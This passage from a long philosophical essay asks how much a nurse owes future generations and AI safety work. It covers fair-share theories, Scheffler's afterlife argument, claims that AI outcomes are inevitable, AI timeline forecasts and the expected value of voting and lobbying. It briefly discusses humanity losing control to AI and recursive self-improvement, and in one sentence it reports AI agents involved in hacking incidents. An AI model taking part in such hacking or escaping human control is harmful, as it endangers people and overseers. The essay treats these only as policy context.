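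This compromise seems less sensible when the number of possible beneficiaries is very large. Mogensen assumes that 10<sup>16</sup> people could live in the future. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 100 million lives on average. Most people would say that the nurse needn't die for so small a change in the odds. But to permit this, *k* must be above 100 million, which means valuing her own life at more than 100 million strangers' lives.

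She would then have the same permission in ordinary rescues. With *k* at 100 million, she needn't accept more than a one-in-a-million risk of death to save 100 people for certain. Greaves and MacAskill put the risk from driving 500 miles at about one in a million, so she could refuse to drive 600 miles to save 100 lives. That is plainly wrong, since any decent person would make the drive. A low *k* would avoid this result but leave her with almost no protection from the demands of the far future.

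Another option is to limit her total sacrifice instead of multiplying the weight of her own interests. Derek Parfit suggested something like this for future generations. If she owed at most a tenth of her income and one evening a week, she would owe the same whether 10<sup>10</sup> or 10<sup>30</sup> people were still to come. But if she had given her full tenth by October, a strict limit would let her walk past a child drowning in a pond in November, even though she should save the child. A workable limit probably needs an exception for nearby emergencies, and Singer would ask why distance should matter.

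### Fair shares

In *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory*, Liam Murphy (2000) objects to Singer's principle because it is unfair, rather than because it demands too much. When most people do nothing, the principle requires the few who help to do everyone else's part as well. Murphy argues that complaints about the size of moral demands do little more than defend the way people already live.

*The demands of beneficence* (Murphy, 1993) therefore treats doing good as a joint project. Each person should do as much as she would have to if everyone did their part, and she doesn't have to do more when others fail to. If the nurse has done her share, she may go to choir with a clear conscience even though work remains. But on this view she still owes her whole share, however large, even if others do nothing.

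Singer had already rejected a similar argument. If 80 million people each gave £5 to the refugees, they would raise £400 million, roughly what the refugees needed for a year beyond the aid already given. If only a tenth of those people gave, the refugees would be £360 million short. Anyone who gave more than £5 would then prevent more suffering, even though £5 each would have been enough if everyone had given.

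When some people fail to help, it is unfair to those still in need as well as to the donors. *Fair Shares and Others' Responsibilities* (2008) points out that the people in need suffer far more from this than a donor who pays a little extra. If two children are drowning and the only other adult walks away, it's hard to believe that the nurse is allowed to save one child and go home.

Limiting people to their fair share may also protect them less when the demands come from the far future. Saving would do little good if later generations wasted the money, but if they kept saving too, each dollar put aside now could do good for thousands of years. Similarly, preventing extinction is worth more if later people will also be careful. So full cooperation, which keeps each person's share small in the case of poverty, can make it larger here. Nor do the failures of past generations reduce the nurse's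 share under Murphy's principle, because Murphy counts cooperation only from now on.

Mogensen concludes that existing fair-share theories are "toothless" against these demands. That seems right for saving, because saving a bit more nearly always helps somebody later. It is less clear for a project with a limited cost. Shulman and Thornley's programme against global catastrophes would cost each American about $1,200 over ten years, or $10 a month. If this programme were the only useful work available, the nurse could pay her share and keep both her evenings.

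### If everyone died thirty days later

The arguments so far treat the future as competing with the nurse's own life, but Scheffler later argued that her own life may depend on it. In *The Afterlife*, lectures given at Berkeley, Scheffler (2012) uses "afterlife" to mean that other people go on living after one's own death. He asks his audience to imagine that they will live to a normal old age and die naturally, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth 30 days after their deaths.

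The asteroid wouldn't shorten the nurse's life by a day, so if she cared only about her own experiences she'd have little reason to mind. Scheffler expects that nearly everybody would mind very much, and would lose interest in a lot of what they now do. Some of this could be grief for particular people, since her sister might die in the collision. So he adds a second case, in which people simply stop being able to have children. Everyone alive gets a full life, and humanity ends when the last of them dies. If people would still despair, they must care whether strangers are born after they are gone. (Or they might just dread being 85 in a world without young nurses, which is a more selfish worry.)

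Some activities would obviously lose their purpose. Few people would begin medical research that needed 40 years to produce a treatment. Bioethics Today's *The Importance of the Collective Afterlife for Human Values* lists others that Scheffler thinks people would stop valuing, including political activism, protecting the environment and building up institutions. He suspects that people might also value music, philosophy and history less, and possibly even food, drink and sex. NYU Law (2012) quotes his explanation that people judge what is important against the background of a continuing human history, and that without it their sense of importance "begins to erode".

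If Scheffler is right even about food and music, the nurse can't fall back on simple pleasures when the future looks bad. Mark Johnston, reviewing *Death and the Afterlife* in Boston Review, accepts that people facing the asteroid might become detached from such pleasures, although a good meal doesn't need any later event to complete it. Demoralised people lose interest in many things that are still good. *Time, Value, and Collective Immortality* (Cholbi, 2015) describes Scheffler's conjecture as a claim about what people's attitudes and practices rest on. Even if it's true, they might be wrong to stop enjoying dinner.

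The lectures became a book with replies by four philosophers, listed in the review *Death and the Afterlife* (2015). Harry Frankfurt thought Scheffler had overstated how much would be lost, because people value things such as music and friendship for their own sake. Wolf pointed out that humanity will die out eventually, and hardly anyone treats that as a reason to stop working or singing. It isn't obvious why an end in 60 years should make life pointless if an end in a billion years doesn't. She thought people might recover from the shock and find they still had good reason to look after one another. Seana Shiffrin suggested that people may also care about *why* the things they value come to an end, so part of the horror might come from losing everything to a random asteroid strike.

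Wolf's reply is the most useful one for the nurse because it separates how people would feel at first from what they would still have reason to do. Patients in the infertile world would still be in pain, and relieving it would be worthwhile even without a next generation, while medical research with a 40-year horizon would not be. A person who took the prospect of a doomed future seriously might sensibly leave research to care for patients.

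None of this shows that she has to work for the future to enjoy the present. She relies on clean water every day without working at the waterworks, and she could likewise rely on humanity's survival while giving her attention to her sister and the choir. But Scheffler's argument counts against telling her not to *care* whether anyone comes after her, since some of what she enjoys may be worth less to her if nobody does. Even the contented 81-year-old in Legacy Branch has a granddaughter replanting kelp forests.

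But people don't get clean water unless somebody runs the waterworks. Similarly, if the nurse's life is better because others work to protect the future, fairness gives her a reason to do a share of that work, even if she owes the unborn nothing. It doesn't give her a reason to devote her whole life to it.

Scheffler's asteroid is also certain to hit, while real dangers are usually uncertain. If there were a 10 percent chance that nobody would be alive to use a new treatment, a researcher would still have 90 percent of her original reason to look for it. Most research projects have a greater than 10 percent chance of failing for ordinary reasons, and people work on them anyway.

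## Whether AI deciding the future leaves human choices without effect

If AI will determine the future whatever anyone does, the nurse doesn't need a moral prerogative to go to choir, because giving up her evenings couldn't help. Greek philosophers debated a very similar argument more than 2,000 years ago.

### The lazy argument

The Stoics held that fate governs everything. Their opponents replied with the "lazy argument", which is about a sick person:

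1. If your fate is to recover, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
2. If your fate is not to recover, you won't recover whether or not you call a doctor.
3. One or the other is your fate.
4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

The same argument would imply that nobody needs to eat. Bailly points out, in notes for a university course on Stoicism, that it works for almost any future event, so it would make all effort unnecessary.

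Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in the third century BC, accepted fate but rejected the first step. The patient may be fated to recover *because* he calls a doctor, in which case he won't recover without one. Cicero reports a similar example, in which Milo is fated to wrestle at Olympia but still needs an opponent.

The Stoic scholar Keith Seddon, quoted in Classical Wisdom's *Fate and Free Will*, objects that this doesn't refute the fatalist, since calling the doctor was fated too. That may be a problem for anyone who wants the patient's choice to be free. But the nurse only needs to know whether her choices have effects, and a choice can have effects even if earlier events caused it.

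AI might turn out well because people campaigned for safety rules. It would therefore be the same mistake to argue that if AI is going to turn out well, it will do so whether or not anyone campaigns. A forecaster who gives a good outcome an 80 percent chance may have assumed that thousands of people will work hard for it.

Still, Chrysippus showed only that an action *can* matter. If six doctors are already at the bedside, calling a seventh probably won't change anything. Logic can't settle whether human choices about AI are more like calling the first doctor or the seventh.

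### Three meanings of "determine"

Someone who says that AI will determine the future could mean any of these:

- AI will carry out most decisions.
- Human choices made beforehand will fix what AI does.
- The result would be the same whatever people chose.

Suppose a woman leaves her money in a trust for her grandchildren's education. For 50 years after her death, a trustee makes every decision about the money, but always for the purpose she wrote down. If she had named an animal sanctuary instead, he would have made different decisions.

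Effort is pointless only if the result would be the same whatever people chose, which is the inevitability claim. If human choices determine what AI does, effort before the hand-off to AI becomes more important. Legacy Branch accepts that human choices will determine the terms of the hand-off, and tells most people to relax only because few of them get to make those choices.

The effect of a safety law, for example, is

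$$P(\text{good outcome}\mid\text{law})-P(\text{good outcome}\mid\text{no law})$$

Suppose a hand-off is certain, so AI will make all the later decisions with or without the law, but the law would raise the chance of a good outcome from 50 to 60 percent. Nobody could work out that gain of 10 percentage points just from knowing who will make the decisions in 2050.

People also mean different things by "losing control". *Quickly, There's No Time* quotes the forecaster Eli Lifland, who worried in November 2026 that humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" complained that some people use such phrases to mean extinction and others to mean a gradual loss of influence. Mowshowitz distinguishes several dates, including a point of no return after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. The nurse's work has to take effect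 before that point. The point could come before the hand-off if a company built a system that nobody could later correct, or long after it if people kept the power to overrule AI.

### The best case for inevitability

Someone can argue that powerful AI is inevitable because of competition, without appealing to fate. Suppose three companies would reach powerful AI in 24, 26 and 27 months. If the leader stops for good, powerful AI arrives only two months later, and the company that builds it may be less careful. Each company can see this, so each has a reason to continue even if all three would prefer to stop.

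The same goes for states. The *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, warns that if an American company soon trains an AI system able to replace its human researchers, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and maybe the system itself. A government that held back its own companies might then only change who builds such a system first.

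Individual workers are easier to replace than companies. If an engineer resigns in protest, her employer hires someone nearly as good. A mass walkout would be harder to ignore, but it has less effect as AI takes over the work. Lifland and colleagues define a "superhuman AI researcher" as roughly the point where a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. After that, the company could continue its research during a strike.

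Competition might also determine what AI does. If one company has people check every large decision and its rival lets AI decide in seconds, the rival may win the customers. The AI systems that survive would then be the ones that compete best, whatever their designers had hoped for. This is the most worrying part of the argument that human choices will have no effect, because competition could determine the terms on which people hand decisions to AI as well as when they do it.

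Recent events give some support to the view that human choices will have no effect. After AI agents were involved in several hacking incidents, Dario Amodei called for a voluntary worldwide slowdown. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed the call, but Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump disagreed. In a comment on *You will be OK*, an employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that AI could cause extinction, wrote that he was trying to bring about a slowdown but didn't think laws, an economic backlash or public opinion were likely to produce one.

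However, most of this shows only that one company or country can't achieve much by stopping alone. If all three companies in the example stopped, powerful AI wouldn't arrive in 27 months. Mowshowitz thinks the outlook is grim, but he writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that governments could still stop the labs, or the labs could choose to stop. The employee who expects no slowdown keeps working toward one, which is consistent if success is unlikely but possible.

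### Cases where the path mattered

Competition doesn't always prevent countries from jointly restraining a profitable technology. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, even though any company that stopped alone would have lost sales to its rivals. Stopping AI would be harder, because manufacturers of those chemicals could switch to substitutes and nobody hoped to gain global dominance from them.

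The same technology can reach people everywhere and still leave them living very differently. Korea had one language and a long shared history when it was divided in 1945. Electricity, antibiotics and computers were invented regardless of what Koreans did, yet life in Seoul and Pyongyang has differed greatly for decades. A defender of inevitability could answer that powerful AI would let one political system spread over the whole world, so no such contrast could exist, but it would then matter a great deal which system spread.

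AI companies have also changed what they do in response to events and to each other. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the time the company's researchers spent on safety and alignment rose by 77 percent between January and September 2026, and that it rose faster after OpenAI responded to a July incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. After OpenAI published figures on how often its AI agents complete real research tasks, Google DeepMind published a similar chart, as Naam notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Nobody knows yet whether these changes will affect how AI turns out.

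The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued in a September 2026 post that people can stay in control without checking every task, as long as they remain involved at enough points in the process. They could lose that control under full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors without human help. Narayanan thinks the choice of whether to allow this is especially important, and that governments could regulate it more easily than superintelligence in general. If he is right, two companies with equally capable AI might leave people with very different amounts of control.

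So the arrival of powerful AI looks much closer to inevitable than the terms on which it arrives, though nobody can rule out that competition will settle those too. Alexander of Aphrodisias, an ancient critic of the Stoics, addressed this kind of doubt. He argued that people who wrongly believe everything is necessary may become lazy and fail to do good things, while people who wrongly believe it isn't make only a verbal mistake. For the nurse, the second mistake would be more than verbal, since she might give up an evening a week for nothing. But if everyone who could help made the first mistake, people could lose a good future.

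### How soon

Even if human choices matter, they have to take effect while the outcome can still be changed. Predicted timelines for AI progress got much shorter in November 2026, at least among people who already expected rapid change.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a system completes half the time. The figure was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that it doubles about every 3.6 months and that public models now reach up to 27 hours. A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is 6.2 doublings from 27, so if this trend continues, AI would reach year-long tasks in about 22 months, in autumn 2028. In January, METR (2026) estimated that the time horizon had doubled every 89 days since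 2024. At that rate, AI would reach year-long tasks in spring 2028.

Most of those tasks have answers that a computer can check. The models did worse when METR tried tasks that depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR staff asked models to design new tests of AI and considered none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A system could therefore do a year's worth of programming and still be poor at choosing which programs to write.

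A separate METR report, released on 5 November, influenced forecasters more. METR researchers spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and concluded that its AI was improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that their range was 1.3 to 3 times as fast, and that they guessed about 80 percent of the speed-up came from Anthropic using its own AI for research. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80 percent figure, so outsiders have to rely heavily on METR's judgement.

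OpenAI published more detailed data two weeks later. Between March and October, its agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. But Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that OpenAI found only a small increase in how fast its models were improving. The company still aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

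The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts the most. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had shortened only slightly. At that point Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave a 50 percent chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029, and Lifland's midpoint was around 2030. After the METR report, all the forecasters who wrote the November update thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

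These forecasters have also overestimated the pace of progress. Their 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, had AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent. But in August, even their most aggressive model gave less than a 4 percent chance to the speed-up they inferred from METR's report three months later. Someone who changed her life plans after each update would have changed them several times this year.

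The November forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. The forecasters want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, which would make their dates wrong. So the forecast doesn't support the claim that the outcome is inevitable, although people often quote it as if it did.

Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. He thinks a good plan has to work whether AI gets there that soon or takes longer.

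### Why others expect decades

The writer Ramez Naam thinks these forecasts rest on the wrong measurements. He calculates that AI completes 80 percent of real tasks inside AI companies when those tasks take a human about nine minutes at Google, or 16 at OpenAI after some adjustments. Estimates based on METR's tests are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Part of the gap arises because a specialist may finish a task up to ten times faster than the generally skilled people METR tested. Naam is persuasive about how much AI can do on messy work today, but his case for slow progress is weaker, since OpenAI's success rate on the four-to-eight-hour tasks nearly tripled in seven months.

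He also doubts that AI will improve itself at a runaway pace. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam estimates that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. Roughly speaking, if 10 points of improvement in one round of AI research led to only one or two extra points in the next, the extra gains would soon shrink to almost nothing. He admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he may be doing the same.

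Barak, writing around the start of 2026, expects people to be needed for at least several decades. He thinks AI will improve at different speeds in different areas, and wouldn't be surprised if it cured cancer before San Francisco cut the red tape for new buildings. He doubts that human-level AI will arrive on a particular day, and expects that people won't agree it has arrived until six months or a year afterwards. The nurse might therefore lose some of her remaining time before she knows it is running out.

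Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for a slow change in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count electricity as a normal technology, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. They reject the view of AI as something like a separate, superintelligent species. In a July 2026 interview in Persuasion, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan said that more capable systems will take decades to affect the world because there are so many bottlenecks along the way. He thinks people have a lot of collective control over those effects in the meantime.

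Narayanan's favourite evidence is software. AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, but they still need engineers, and it isn't clear that the people who use the software are much better off. He expects the same elsewhere, with AI doing whatever people can specify as a task and people doing the work in between. However, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says the framework holds unless something like recursive self-improvement causes a sudden break, which the AI Futures Project expects. His argument is therefore a good guide to a world without such a break, but it can't show that the break won't happen.

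Some of these people disagree less than their dates suggest. For example, AI could replace the researchers at Anthropic in 2027 while hospitals still need nurses in 2045. She couldn't use either event to tell exactly when the hand-off to AI happens, since governments could give AI the large decisions before or after hospitals give it the small ones.

### What she has time to do

Suppose the nurse gives a 25 percent chance to a hand-off by the end of 2030, 40 percent to one between 2031 and 2045, and 35 percent to a later one or none. She made these numbers up, but they allow for both Lifland's view and Narayanan's. For simplicity, she treats the hand-off as the point of no return. She also assumes it is equally likely in each year from 2027 to 2030, and equally likely in each year from 2031 to 2045.

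She considers four actions. She could move within a year to a job that uses skills she already has, such as advising her hospital on which AI systems to buy. She could vote in November 2028 for candidates who might pass a law by the end of 2029. She could retrain and start working in AI policy at the end of 2033. Or she could help set up an inspectorate for medical AI, which might take ten years to become effective. The table gives the chance that each action would start to have an effect before the hand-off.

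| Action | Works from the end of | Hand-off by 2030 | Hand-off 2031–2045 | Later or never | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move to a related job | 2027 | 75% | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| Vote in 2028 | 2029 | 25% | 100% | 100% | 81% |
| Retrain for AI policy | 2033 | 0% | 80% | 100% | 67% |
| Build an inspectorate | 2036 | 0% | 60% | 100% | 59% |

The inspectorate's overall figure is 0.25 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.35 × 1 = 0.59. If she planned around 2029 alone, she would dismiss both the inspectorate and the retraining as useless. If she takes all the possible dates into account, the inspectorate is worth choosing over the job move if it would do more than about 1.6 times as much good once it was working (0.94 ÷ 0.59).

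A much more alarmed nurse might put the chance of a hand-off at 70 percent by 2030, 20 percent from 2031 to 2045, and 10 percent for later or never. The job move would then have an 83 percent chance of working in time and the inspectorate 22 percent, so the inspectorate would have to do nearly four times as much good to be equally worthwhile. It might, since a successful inspectorate could protect patients in every hospital in the country, while the job move affects one.

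The table leaves out how much good each action would do, and whether a law or an inspectorate would still have any effect after the hand-off. It also treats each action as useless until it is finished, which is too harsh, because the people planning the inspectorate could publish draft safety standards in their second year and hospitals could start using them. If the hand-off came by 2030, few people would have had time to act, so a quick action might do more good than the same action in 2040.

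She could take the hospital job now and wait until the end of 2028 to decide about retraining. If she then retrained, she would finish at the end of 2035 instead of 2033, and her chance of finishing in time would fall from 67 to 62 percent. But before spending years on a new qualification, she would know whether AI had replaced the researchers in 2027, as Lifland and his colleagues expect.

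## How much one person can change

Even if the nurse acts in time, she may change very little. Hanson thinks people in nearly every age have had hardly any influence over the distant future. But a tiny chance of changing something enormous can still be worth a lot. Voting is a useful example because statisticians have estimated the chance that one vote decides an election.

### What a vote is worth

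One vote decides a US presidential election only if the voter's state would otherwise be tied and that state decides the national result. Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, used state forecasts a week before the 2008 election to estimate the probability of each condition, then multiplied the two. An average voter had a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the election. In New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado, the chance was about 1 in 10 million.

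Even a chance that small can justify an hour in a queue, because a president affects everyone in the United States, which had about 300 million people in 2008. If the better candidate would leave the average American $100 better off, the total benefit is $30 billion, and a 1 in 60 million chance of producing it is worth $500. If voting takes $20 worth of the nurse's time, it does more good than it costs whenever the better candidate is worth more than $4 to the average American. Nearly all of that benefit goes to other people, so voting isn't worth the time for someone purely selfish.

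Parfit (1981) used the same reasoning. He concluded that, on the odds he assumed, a benevolent person should vote if the better candidate would bring Americans an average net benefit more than half as great as the burden of voting. He thought he would have to be pretty cynical to doubt that the benefit would be that large. On the 2008 odds, a fifth would be enough.

In a bigger country each vote is less likely to be decisive, but the result affects more people. *A new argument for estimating the probability* (2024) quotes a short proof by Toby Ord that these effects roughly cancel. Ord assumes that the probability distribution over vote shares has a single peak. Under that assumption, if the election isn't a foregone conclusion, the chance of casting the decisive vote can't be much lower than 1 divided by the number of voters. Voting is therefore worthwhile roughly when electing the better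 candidate would benefit the average citizen more than the voter gives up by voting.

### When most contributions do nothing

If a candidate wins by 10,000 votes, none of her supporters changed the result alone, although together they decided it. Other collective efforts can also have thresholds. Suppose a senator ignores an issue until 100 constituents have called about it, then tells her staff to draft a bill. If a caller doesn't know how many people have already called, and is equally likely to be any of the hundred, she has a 1 percent chance of triggering the draft, so her call is worth 1 percent of a drafted bill on average.

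Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, objects to this reply to the claim that one person makes no difference. Part of his case, as *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) explains, is that people may know about buffers that keep them away from a threshold. For example, a shop that already throws away some of its meat may not order less when one customer stops buying it. If the nurse knows that only 12 people ever call the senator about AI, she can be almost sure that her call won't be the hundredth. The average of 1 percent would then greatly overstate her influence.

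He is right that an average can mislead someone who knows more about her own position. For example, Gelman (2016) estimated that a vote in Pennsylvania had a 1 in 2 million chance of deciding that year's presidential election, while a vote in Wyoming or Oklahoma had practically no chance of affecting the electoral college result. Gelman still recommended voting in those states, partly because one vote might tip the rounded national result from 50–50 to 51–49.

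But knowing more can also raise the estimate. If 95 people have called, the nurse's call is worth much more than 1 percent of a bill. If only 12 have called but her group could find another 88 callers, the group has a good reason to organise them. So before she gives up her evenings, she should ask whether the campaign could plausibly reach the threshold.

### Eighty lives or almost none

Nobody can estimate the odds of averting an AI catastrophe from polls, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose the nurse campaigns one evening a week for ten years, and that this gives her a 1 in 100 million chance of preventing a catastrophe that would kill 8 billion people. The expected number of lives saved is

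$$8{,}000{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{1}{100{,}000{,}000} = 80$$

At $4,000 a life, the price Greaves and MacAskill give for mosquito nets, she would have to donate $320,000 to do as much good.

However, the campaign could backfire, perhaps by holding back a careful company while a reckless one carries on. Suppose that if her effort makes any difference, there is a 55 percent chance that it prevents the catastrophe and a 45 percent chance that it causes one. The expected number of lives falls to

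$$80 \times (0.55 - 0.45) = 8$$

This is equivalent to donating $32,000 for nets. If she could instead earn $60 after tax by working an extra shift on each of those 520 evenings, she could donate $31,200, which would do about as much good as campaigning.

If her chance of making a difference is 1 in a trillion, the expected number of lives saved is 0.0008. She could then do as much good by giving about $3 for nets, and still go to choir for those ten years.

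Reasonable people could easily disagree by that much. An optimist might think that a safety law would cut the risk of catastrophe by 1 percentage point, that the campaign would raise the chance of such a law by 1 point, and that the nurse would contribute a ten-thousandth of the campaign's effect. Multiplying these gives 1 in 100 million. A sceptic might reduce both percentages to a tenth of a point and the nurse's share to a millionth, which gives 1 in a trillion. The optimist's estimate makes her work on the campaign 10,000 times more valuable than the sceptic's does.

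So Legacy Branch could accept all the expected-value reasoning and still send her to choir. A strong longtermist would also count future generations, which could make even a trillionth worth acting on. But counting them also makes a mistake worse by the same factor. If her effort is as likely to cause a catastrophe as to prevent one, its expected value is zero however many people are at stake.

### Whether she would be helping at all

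If the campaign were more likely to do harm than good, she would have a good reason to stay away even if she had nothing else to do.

Philosophers call a more general version of this problem "cluelessness". Hájek (2024) writes in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals* that we have no idea what most of the consequences of our actions will be. If the nurse holds a door for a stranger, the delay of a few seconds might change which children are born over the following centuries, and one of them could be a tyrant.

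The usual reply is to judge actions by their expected value. *The Cluelessness Objection* uses James Lenman's distinction between consequences people can foresee and those nobody could know about. If the unknowable ones are as likely to be good as bad, they cancel out on average, so a nurse can decide to hold a door open because it's polite.

Hilary Greaves accepts this for cases like the door, but in her 2016 paper *Cluelessness* she argues that it fails for many decisions altruists care about. In what she calls "complex cluelessness", people have specific reasons to expect both good and bad effects, but no clear way to weigh those reasons against each other. They can't assume that the two sides are equal just because they don't know which is bigger.

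Slowing down American AI is arguably an example, since many people fear it would let China take the lead. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, the United States could probably stay ahead, because Chinese developers would slow down too. They learn from American models and copy techniques that others have already shown to work. They are six or seven months behind, the article says, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American companies closely. A reader who found this convincing might raise the chance that the nurse's campaign helps to 65 percent, while one who didn't might lower it to 45. At odds of 1 in 100 million, the campaign would save 24 lives on average by the first estimate and lose 8 by the second.

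If the nurse can't narrow that range, she can't use expected value to decide whether to campaign. Singing also has consequences she can't foresee, but she has no particular reason to think it will cause or prevent a catastrophe, and she knows she enjoys it. This seems a better reason to stay at choir than how little influence she has. It's also a reason to prefer campaigns that would more clearly help, such as one to make dangerous AI models harder to steal.

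### Whether to ignore tiny chances

Some people would disregard a 1 in 100 million chance altogether. Parfit granted that it may be irrational to think about a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person. But most of us don't think it irrational for a nuclear engineer to consider the same chance of killing a million people.

Ignoring every chance below some cut-off also goes wrong when small chances add up. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* discusses everyday examples such as the one-in-a-million risk of dying on a 500-mile drive. At that rate, the risk on a ten-mile trip is 1 in 50 million. If the nurse ignored anything below 1 in 10 million, she would never think about safety on a short drive, but over 30,000 such trips she would have about a 1 in 1,700 chance of dying. Likewise, a million campaigners with a 1 in 100 million chance each would have about a 1 percent chance between them, which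 they'd lose if each decided her own chance was too small to count.

Beckstead and Thomas argued in 2020 that people can't avoid the problem by discarding small probabilities. Someone could be offered a long series of gambles, each with a very slightly lower chance of winning than the last but a prize a thousand times bigger. Each gamble looks better than the one before, but by the end the chance of winning anything is almost zero. Someone who refuses the last gamble must at some point have turned down a vastly bigger prize because of a trivial drop in the odds.

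But if the nurse never ignores a tiny chance, anybody who makes a big enough promise can exploit her. Suppose a stranger asks her for $5 and promises to save 10<sup>30</sup> lives by magic. If she thinks there is even a 1 in 10<sup>20</sup> chance that he is telling the truth, the expected number of lives saved is 10 billion, and she should hand over the money. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* defends discarding small probabilities to avoid such conclusions.

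Where a number comes from seems to matter more here than its size. Polls and past elections support the voting odds. The nurse has no evidence about the stranger's magic, and she could just as easily suppose that he will kill 10<sup>30</sup> people if she pays. Her campaign falls between the two, because she has some evidence about whether politicians listen to constituents but very little about whether a given law would prevent a catastrophe.

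### What happens when constituents call

In 2011 a Michigan health group campaigned for a bill requiring every public school to adopt an anti-bullying policy. Bergan and Cole (2015), in *Call Your Legislator*, used part of the campaign as an experiment, randomly assigning each state legislator a target of 0, 22, 33 or 65 calls. A consulting firm phoned constituents, described the bill, and connected those who were willing to their legislator's office. Legislators assigned to receive calls were about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill than those assigned none.

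Among legislators who received calls, the number of calls made no detectable difference. Bergan (2015) suggests that state legislators hear from so few constituents on most subjects that even a handful can be enough. If so, the first few callers have far more influence than the sixtieth. He also expects calls to have less effect on better-known or more partisan issues. Bullying got fairly little attention in 2011, whereas AI safety is now in the news almost every day, so the nurse should expect an effect of less than 12 points.

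An earlier experiment by Bergan in New Hampshire found a 20-point increase after an average of three emails per legislator. *Writing Your Representatives* explains that each of those legislators represents about 3,000 people. Members of Congress were already getting 1,000 to 1,500 messages a week in 2013.

*Writing Your Representatives* estimates how many messages it would take to change the outcome of a vote. It combines cautious versions of the two results with data on how often a small shift in votes would have changed an outcome in Congress. The median estimate is 17,000 messages for the Michigan legislature and 2.2 million for Congress (range 810,000 to 17 million). The calculation assumes that every message is equally useful, which the Michigan experiment gives some reason to doubt.

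Suppose one letter from the nurse has a 1 in 2.2 million chance of deciding whether an AI safety bill becomes law. If the law would cut the risk of 8 billion deaths by a hundredth of a percentage point, the letter saves about 0.36 lives on average. At the same 55–45 odds of helping or harming, this falls to 0.036 lives, about as many as a $145 donation for nets would save. If the law would cut the risk by only one in a million, the letter is worth about $1.45. Even that might justify the two minutes it takes to sign a pre-written letter, but 520 evenings are harder to justify.

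Professional lobbying isn't clearly better. *Writing Your Representatives* also describes four field experiments with real lobbyists, which found no significant effect on legislators' positions. But the experiments tested only one or two meetings with each legislator, and lobbyists usually say their influence comes from relationships they build over years.

### The ban on state AI laws

Influence is hard to trace outside an experiment, as the best-known recent vote on AI shows. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

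Many people had fought the ban. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors wrote to Congress against it. PauseAI US, which wants to pause the development of the most advanced AI, called on its supporters to act. Amodei also opposed the ban publicly, even though he runs an AI company.

Marsha Blackburn, a senator from Tennessee, may have affected the outcome far more by abandoning a compromise than by casting her vote. The ban would still have been removed if 48 of the 99 senators who voted against it had switched sides, but the result had been much less certain a few days earlier. Blackburn wanted to protect her state's law against AI copies of musicians' voices. She agreed to a five-year version of the ban with its main supporter, Ted Cruz, then abandoned the deal and backed the ban's removal.

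A phone call from a Tennessee musician might have helped change her mind, or the governors might have done it, or she might have decided without either. Nobody randomly assigned senators to receive calls, so we can't tell from the vote how much an ordinary caller contributed. The vote also didn't settle the matter. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* mentions new proposals to override state laws, though these at least offer some federal rules in exchange.

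Other campaigns have got politicians' attention without getting a law passed. By December 2025, ControlAI, a group that helps people write to their representatives about extinction risk, had persuaded more than 100 British parliamentarians to support binding rules for the most powerful AI systems. Signing a statement is much easier for a politician than passing a law that companies oppose.

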